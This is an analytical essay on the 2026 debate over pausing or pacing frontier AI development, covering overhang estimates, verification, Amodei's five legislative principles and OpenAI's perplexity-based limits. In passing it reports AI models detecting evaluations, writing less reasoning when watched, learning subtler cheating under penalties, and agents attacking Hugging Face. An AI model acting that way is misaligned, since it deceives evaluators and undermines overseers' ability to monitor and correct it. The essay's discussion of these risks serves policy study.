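If *p* is 10 per cent, the government should give up a benefit of 1 if the possible loss is more than 9, and a benefit of 100 if the possible loss is more than 900. Halting a more valuable technology can therefore still be rational, but the danger has to be proportionally greater, and the government has to believe that it is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies this idea to competing states and concludes that a moratorium is in a state's own interest once the expected harm from losing control of AI is great enough. It argues that governments may be closer to that point than people assume, citing opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The declaration is weak evidence for this, though, because signing it required almost no sacrifice, and a government that halted AI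 could lose its most valuable industry.

Governments acted on nuclear testing, cloning and dangerous viruses after events anyone could understand: fallout from tests, a cloned sheep and a series of laboratory accidents. The scientists who halted recombinant DNA work didn't wait for an accident, but they gave up only a few months of research. A halt to frontier AI would require a far larger sacrifice, and if its advocates are right about the danger, it would have to start before the most convincing evidence arrived.

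## Would a pause make AI safer?

Someone can agree that AI is dangerous and still think a pause would waste time or make things worse. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection by asking, "Pause to do what?" He thinks a pause could increase the risk of an AI takeover. That could happen if researchers learned little during the pause and developers then rushed to catch up, or if less careful developers used the time to take the lead.

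### What would people do with the time?

On 18 November, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models. They would use the pause to make those models more reliable, close the loopholes that let users get around safeguards, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

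Companies could do all this without a pause, but competition gives them reasons to skip it. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If a pause had covered every company, OpenAI would have lost much less by waiting.

Hendrycks's list would mostly make present models safer. It doesn't include a way to control a superintelligence, and nobody knows how long it would take to find such a method. Many researchers hope that AI systems will find it while speeding up AI research. A pause would delay these systems, which is a drawback if the plan is any good. But Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, notes that Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, and people would also have to trust systems whose goals they can't check.

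### Paul Christiano's case for slowing down now

Paul Christiano has an unusually specific answer to Patel's question. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, which works on theoretical alignment methods in case today's methods fail, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. He was among the researchers who expected people to learn a lot about alignment through trial and error, so his alarm is harder to dismiss than a lifelong pessimist's.

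Christiano made his case in November 2026, in three public lectures and on Patel's podcast. He gives three figures, which are easy to confuse:

- If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", he says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026).
- If nobody slows down, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government.
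- The risk of a takeover in the next year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. This figure allows for the chance that developers do slow down.

Christiano says he has no quantitative model behind these numbers and no reference class to check them against. Mowshowitz, who shares most of his fears, thinks many forecasters have recently moved their dates too far and tells readers to prepare for life to look mostly normal in 2029.

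Christiano wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets, not until somebody solves alignment. He reasons that developers will probably need to slow down or stop later, when their systems are much more dangerous. If a company builds such a system and decides not to use it, a foreign government could steal the weights. The company would then have a rival with an identical system, and couldn't keep waiting without falling behind. So the ability to stop later depends on security, which is too weak now.

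A hypothetical example shows when this works. If a company is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and there is a 75 per cent chance that somebody steals its best model, it has on average 8 × 0.25 = 2 months in which to stop safely. If it pauses for three months to improve security and the chance of theft falls to 25 per cent, the average rises to 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 months. If the security work took six months, the average would fall to 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 months, and the company would have done better not to pause.

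The plan therefore depends on how quickly security can improve. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it is impossible to protect a model from a state once it is running on a large share of the world's cloud computers, and that there is only some chance of protecting one that stays inside the company. If he is right, companies might never meet Christiano's condition unless it applies to unreleased models.

### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

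Nora Belrose, who was then working on interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, made an early and influential case against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, that capabilities would jump when the pause ended, and that research would go underground or move to countries with looser rules.

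The first reason is a good one. Before capable language models existed, many safety researchers theorised about systems quite different from the ones developers went on to build. A pause in 2019 would have left them without most of what they now study.

There was no pause in 2023, so her prediction can't be checked directly. Researchers did get the stronger models she wanted them to have, and they have learned a lot from them, including that reading a model's chain of thought can expose cheating. But stronger models are also becoming harder to learn from. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that it was being read. Christiano adds in his lectures that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Belrose's second reason has held up less well. She assumed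 that progress would be gradual by default, but METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without a pause.

### How large a jump could follow?

An overhang is unused computing power or methods that build up during a halt and allow a sudden jump when it ends. If the computing power available for the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year during a two-year halt, the first run afterwards could be 25 times as large as the last one before. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 70 times as many operations to train as GPT-3, so a 25-fold jump would be most of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, in one step.

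For computing power, 25 is an upper bound, because it assumes that companies would keep buying chips as fast as if they could use them for training. They would still need chips to run existing models, and could switch those chips to training later, but a company that can't build a better product has less reason to multiply its spending every year. Developers would also need time to prepare such a large training run, and might not want to risk so much money on a design they had never tried at half the size.

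The effect of limits on chips is easy to calculate if "available computing power" means the stock of chips. With fivefold growth, four fifths of the present stock arrived in the past year. If companies kept buying at that rate without increasing it, and each year's chips were 1.4 times as good for the money, the stock after two years would be

1 + 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 1.4² ≈ 3.7 times its present size.

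The jump also sets a limit on how much a pause can backfire. It shortens the time between the restart and the first dangerous system, but a 25-fold jump only puts developers back where they would have been without the halt. So the dangerous system arrives no earlier than it would have anyway, and what researchers stand to lose is the chance to study the models in between. If they work at a fraction *r* of their usual pace during the halt, the halt leaves them with more safety research overall when

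*r* × length of the halt > time lost after it.

| During a two-year halt | Jump in computing power | Time lost afterwards | Pace of safety research needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases keep growing as before | 25 times | 2 years | 100% of normal |
| Purchases stay at this year's level, chips keep improving | 3.7 times | About 10 months | About 40% |
| No new chips | None | None | Any |

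In the first row, Belrose is right if researchers do worse without new models. In the second, they could work at half speed and a pause would still help. The table leaves out better algorithms, which would make the jump larger if people kept discovering them. Christiano's halt on algorithmic progress or the draft treaty's research ban would prevent that. A government could also raise the limit on training runs in steps when the pause ended.

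### Or would AI never recover?

Some opponents of a pause fear that it would cause a slump in AI progress rather than a jump. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI advances through better chips and rising investment, and that investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably bring an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. The policy writer Anton Leicht raises a related worry in the comments on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to his work. He grants that a pause is meant to gain time, but doubts that today's financial and corporate arrangements would survive it. The companies that restarted AI development might then be worse than the ones that stopped.

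Each of the two feared outcomes makes the other less likely. A 25-fold overhang requires companies to keep buying chips very quickly, while a slump means they have stopped. Someone could reasonably worry about either outcome, but shouldn't give both full weight. A slump would also give safety researchers more time.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts finds it baffling that people fear AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares them to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as useful as its supporters think, people will remember it. Her argument is persuasive for a slump caused by investors but weaker for a legal ban, since several earlier moratoriums outlasted the reasons for them.

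### Would China slow down too?

All of this assumes that the leading developers stop together. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company eight months behind would catch up in eight months at its present speed. It might take longer, because followers copy from leaders and would have less to copy. At half speed, it would take 16 months. Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up during a pause, and that theft is the greater danger. Either way, the lead would eventually run out, and the United States would then have lost much of its influence over what happens next.

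Chinese developers showed little sign of joining the slowdown that Amodei and others called for in September. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode from that month, describes two of them, Zhipu and Moonshot, as "turning the crank". Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither arrangement requires anyone to slow AI development.

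Most advocates don't propose that America pause alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this misunderstanding with an imaginary debate in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual agreement and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter argues that China has more reason to agree because it is losing the race. That is plausible, but the side that is behind also has more to gain by cheating.

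The blogger Scott Alexander still wants a global pause but opposes what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he objects to the view that concerned countries must restrict AI "regardless of whether they expect other countries" to keep racing. He fears that if a global pause fails, which he thinks likely, the most careful developers will have left the race. Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can stop first and resume if nobody follows. If a developer with a six-month lead stopped for two months, it would risk a third of that lead. Irving thinks this may be easier than getting companies to promise to stop if others do, because companies that made such promises would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

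A country could copy Irving's plan, though a law is harder to end than a company policy. American voters might accept the attempt. The pollster David Shor, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after respondents heard about the risk from China. But "action" could mean much less than a pause, and AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance.

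### What inspectors would have to find

A mutual pause lasts only if each side can see that the other has stopped. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security firm Gladstone AI and has briefed American officials, says the technology to confirm this with confidence doesn't exist yet. In the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (Shapira), he also calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to make a direct deal after an AI disaster, such as a month-long blackout that kills two million people. Such a deal would be quicker than a treaty, but a later president could drop it more easily.

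The inspectors in the draft treaty would track chips and check what they are running, but they would not have to find every chip. Ten thousand hidden H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in under two weeks, but a run of 10²⁷ operations would take them more than three years. If the most advanced models were well above the treaty's limit, someone cheating on that scale could break the rules without catching up.

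Algorithms are much harder to check, because an important discovery may fit on a few pages and need no large building. A company could therefore adopt Christiano's halt on algorithmic progress more easily than two governments could verify it. This is a serious weakness if the halt has to last for years.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wrote in July 2026 that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Their letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but didn't ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. People who disagree about a pause can still support this work, because a government would need the tools to stop AI development later and would lose little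 if it never used them.

### Does enforcement need a surveillance state?

Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who now runs the medical technology company Science Corporation, said on the DealBook panel with Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hendrycks's proposal, however, covered only the biggest training runs and left out specialised models such as AlphaFold and voice models. He told the panel he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention", as Constantin quotes him.

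At first, Hendrycks has the stronger argument. The biggest training runs happen in a few enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which can be inspected without reading anyone's messages. The supporter in Alexander's imaginary debate says that monitoring data centres would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring, which governments already accept.

Hodak's objection gets stronger as the pause gets longer. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in five years 16 H100s would need only about a month to train a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today. A government would then have to look for small clusters too, or restrict research as the draft treaty does, which means watching people as well as buildings. A twenty-year pause might therefore need something much closer to what Hodak described than the data-centre inspections needed for a two-year one.

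In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose opposed even a successful global moratorium because she feared that the world government needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny more likely. But states have enforced bans on weapons through inspections and sanctions without creating a world government. The danger would be real if a pause depended on inspecting every computer on Earth, which is another reason to prefer a temporary pause.

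A government can also abuse the power to stop AI even if it doesn't watch everybody. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export control to ban Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI, welcomed the ban because it proved that a government could stop an AI model, though he thought officials had acted "like a clown show" and from bad motives. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, agreed that it set a precedent but called it "a little bit of a small tyranny", since unstructured rules can look selective and vengeful. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable. This is a good argument for writing the threshold, the grounds for a halt and a right of appeal into law, so that officials can't single out a company they dislike.

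### Now or later?

The table sorts the objections by the kind of pause they count against.

| Objection | A pause by one country | A pause by all leading countries | Only a pause that starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers would waste the time | Yes | Yes, unless they can do useful work without stronger models | Partly, since later models may teach them more |
| Progress would jump afterwards | Yes, though rivals may already have moved ahead | Yes, but limits on chips make the jump smaller | No |
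| Rivals would catch up | Yes, and it is the main problem | Only if they cheat or steal | No |
| Nobody could verify it | Verification at home is fairly easy | Yes | Yes, until the tools exist |
| Enforcement would threaten liberty | Yes, if the pause is long or officials have too much discretion | Yes, and the scale is greater | No |
| The public isn't ready | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last objection came up when Kokotajlo debated Erdil, who thinks it is too early to pause. Patel introduced the episode with a line from the discussion, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A government might also manage only one long pause before voters and companies lose patience, in which case it would want to use it when there is most to learn.

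*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, a forum post from July 2026, warns that delaying a pause is risky because the economic incentive to continue will be larger once AI can do most jobs. Its author hopes that unemployment will produce enough anger to outweigh that incentive, but wouldn't rely on it. A reader added that AI companies may be harder to stop once they sell shares to the public.

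If a year's pause just before AI becomes dangerous would be worth three times as much as a year's pause now, waiting is the better choice when the chance of recognising that moment and being able to stop is more than one in three. Christiano doubts that companies would notice in time that things were going wrong, and he doubts that today's security would let them stop if they did. OpenAI, for example, missed weeks of warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. People who share both doubts should want to slow down now. Waiting makes more sense for those who expect the danger to be obvious and governments to act on it quickly.

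## Why do some who accept the danger ask for slower development instead?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees with pause campaigners that AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up, but he asks governments to pace development rather than pause it. The term "pacing" comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter in which AI company employees asked for the tools to slow down together. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself.

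Two things convinced him. The first was that AI was helping to build its own successors, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents that is more capable, but no worse behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own guess, but he runs a company that builds such agents.

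Amodei still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense. Models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

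### Why not stop completely?

In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

Amodei has personal reasons to care about AI's benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

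Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. It's a good question, because the worry about authoritarian states mostly disappears if they stop too. The other two reasons would remain, and Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would still say no.

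Amodei's optimism about extra time makes it harder for him to argue for pacing over a global pause. Suppose two years of work would cut a 10 per cent risk of extinction to 5 per cent. That is 2.5 percentage points a year, more than three times the 0.73 points that would justify a year's delay if AI could prevent every death and only people alive now counted. A two-year halt would then be justified, provided researchers learned as much during it as they would during a slowdown. Amodei could plausibly reply that they need a supply of new models to study, but his case would then depend heavily on how much they can still learn from existing ones.

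### Five principles for a law

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Some agreements between competitors are legally difficult, so he wanted government support for them.

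The November essay turns to legislation. Its five principles, set out most fully in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would apply only to companies at the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to report serious incidents.
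2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would have roughly the access that employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks.
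4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would set capability thresholds, and could block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei's position has changed considerably since June. At that time he called for mandatory testing and said that more aggressive regulation might be needed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Alex Amadori of ControlAI objected to the June essay, arguing that governments have to restrict the development of powerful AI as well as its deployment, and do so worldwide. The November principles address the first point because they cover training and internal use,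 but an American law would still apply only to companies within its jurisdiction.

Under the fifth principle, pacing could become a pause. A company that reaches a threshold has to stop there if it can't show that its safety has improved enough, and if no company can show this, they all have to stop. The main difference from the Sanders–Casar bill is that Amodei would let companies continue until they reach the threshold, while the bill would halt them now. Diario TI reports that he proposes no figures, so it is impossible to say how much later his halt would come.

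Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first three would constrain companies much. He says that leading companies already test their models, and that a company could game a risk report if it wanted to. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another as its real policy. He also thinks that companies have given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

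### What a 90-day wait would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Suppose a company uses each new model to help build the next and takes four months per generation, so it produces three generations a year. If it has to wait 90 days before using each new model this way, each generation takes about seven months, and the company produces about 1.7 a year.

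This calculation assumes that no other work proceeds during the wait. In practice, researchers could carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them *g* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs them

*w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days,

as long as the wait is shorter than the development cycle. With *g* at 1.25, the old model is 80 per cent as fast, so a 90-day wait costs only 18 days. The table shows how many generations a company would produce each year, starting from a cycle of 120 days.

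| Waiting period | No other work proceeds | Work continues with the previous model at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Their conclusion is convincing for the waiting period but less convincing for the whole package, since the power to block models at a threshold could cause a much longer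 delay.

The wait would matter more if AI development became very fast, which is the case it is meant for. A company that could build a generation in 10 days could produce 36 a year. If it had to stop development for 90 days after each one, it would produce fewer than four. But if the company could keep working with its last approved model, it might use that model to build nine new generations during a single wait. None of the nine could speed up the research until its own wait was over, but evaluators would have nine unfamiliar models to examine, each stronger than the one before. A waiting period therefore limits how fast progress can accelerate, but to limit progress itself, a government would also need the thresholds or a much longer wait.

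The AI Futures Project has floated a longer delay, in which only AI trained at least nine months ago could do or assist AI research. If a new generation arrived every four months, the models doing the research would usually be two generations behind the newest. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) mentions this idea and proposes a milder version that an auditor could check. A developer would file a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Developers could keep training the model in the meantime. The author fears that if they had to stop training, they would submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would pile up unused, creating an overhang.

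According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, although he says it may grow. On the assumptions in the table, it would hardly slow the company. Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. It also gives staff a fixed period to find problems, which could be useful even if progress does not slow.

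Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, has called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Whether this is much stricter than a speed limit depends on how the term is defined. Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human developers from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people. He calls the full version "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Banning only the full version would not change current practice, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads. But banning all AI assistance would stop most of the programming at Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code.

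A ban of this kind would have to specify how much people must do. In a reply to Klein, the economist Tyler Cowen drew on the pandemic to object that governments can send only blunt messages. That objection would be a serious problem for such a ban. A company could comply on paper by having an employee approve each step without understanding it, but a rule strict enough to prevent that might also forbid harmless uses of AI in research.

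### OpenAI's limit on how smart AI may become

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the essay *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day that Amodei published his second essay. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

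Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. Elmore and De Simone of PauseAI US have much the same worry, but they want a longer pause, whereas Altman and Brockman want to keep building smarter AI up to a moving limit.

They suggest tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the fragments that actually come next, so a lower score is better. If the model gives each of those fragments a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models.

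Perplexity has serious problems as a legal or industry standard. Suppose two equally good models each give a passage a probability of 1/256. If one splits the passage into eight fragments and the other into four, their perplexities are 256^(1/8), or 2, and 256^(1/4), or 4. An auditor could correct for this by counting characters instead of fragments, but every company would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of its training data.

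Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using perplexity a week earlier, but he concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI does want to combine perplexity with other evaluations and base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. That threshold is a sensible place to start, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has already become harder to monitor.

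Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen to those that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on educational technology, dismisses the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

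This is a little harsh, because OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity scores even though they are commercially sensitive. But the proposal names no inspectors or penalties, even though Altman and Brockman describe how much a company can lose by slowing down without them. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards. Amodei's answer is better. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because a single careless company could endanger everyone.

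### Too little, or a gift to big companies?

Sanders's remark about easing up on the gas pedal sums up the objection from people who want a pause, and Holly Elmore also insists that slowing down is not the same as stopping. If developers are on course to build a system that nobody can control, a four-month delay helps only if somebody uses the time to find a way to control it. Slower development makes sense if it lets safety research catch up. Otherwise, it has to become a pause at some threshold, and campaigners have little reason to trust companies or regulators to recognise when that threshold has been reached.

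A slowdown could also last much longer than a few months. In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios reports that the plan would slow research, force companies to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. The group doesn't run an AI company, so its support for slowing down is harder to explain by commercial interest than Amodei's or Altman's.

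People who dislike regulation suspect that the companies want to shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in remarks reposted by Freedom Bunker that only incumbents can afford the lawyers to deal with such rules, so they would end up writing them. He also complains that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that the outside evaluators would come from a safety movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

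The companies have money at stake. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation that Hot Air puts at about $1.5 trillion. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, so a law that slowed every company would spare Anthropic from slowing down while a rival sped up. That would help Anthropic even if Amodei was sincere about safety.

But several details of Amodei's proposal don't fit the theory that he wants to shut out competitors. It would exempt smaller companies, so a firm like Argil would have nothing to comply with unless it started training frontier models. Large companies often ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if they obey it. Amodei instead wants the federal law to let states go further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

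The charge about evaluators is partly right. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know one another. A government could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them with public money. Le Pogam's worry about officials is also partly justified, since the Trump administration has already used an export control to ban one of Anthropic's models. Amodei would require regulators to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model, but this helps only if courts can enforce it.

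Anthropic's voluntary measures give some idea of how much it is prepared to lose. The company delayed its next training run, moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. That description is at least more honest, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause this February, but it also shows why he asks for a law, because a company can abandon voluntary measures.

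### Does pacing treat AI as an exception?

Much of Amodei's plan is ordinary regulation. Medicines go through trials before sale, aircraft makers report accidents, and regulators work inside banks. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could accept risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators without giving up that view.

The waiting period and the capability limits are unlike the rules for ordinary products. Governments don't tell a carmaker to wait 90 days before using better software to design its next car, or to stop improving its engines until people understand them better. The closest precedents are rules for dangerous viruses and nuclear material, where the work itself can cause a disaster before anyone sells a product. Anyone who supports these two measures has therefore accepted that AI belongs with a small group of unusually dangerous technologies, even though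 Amodei also hopes that AI will be the latest in "a long line of technological miracles".

Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes close to admitting this. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that limiting AI "is not a natural position for me" and that he loves technological acceleration, "but I love people more". His proposed limit would apply even to a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers wanted. Safety rules for cars and medicines don't ban a product for working too well. On this point, he makes a larger exception for AI than many supporters of a pause, who would let development resume once somebody had solved alignment.
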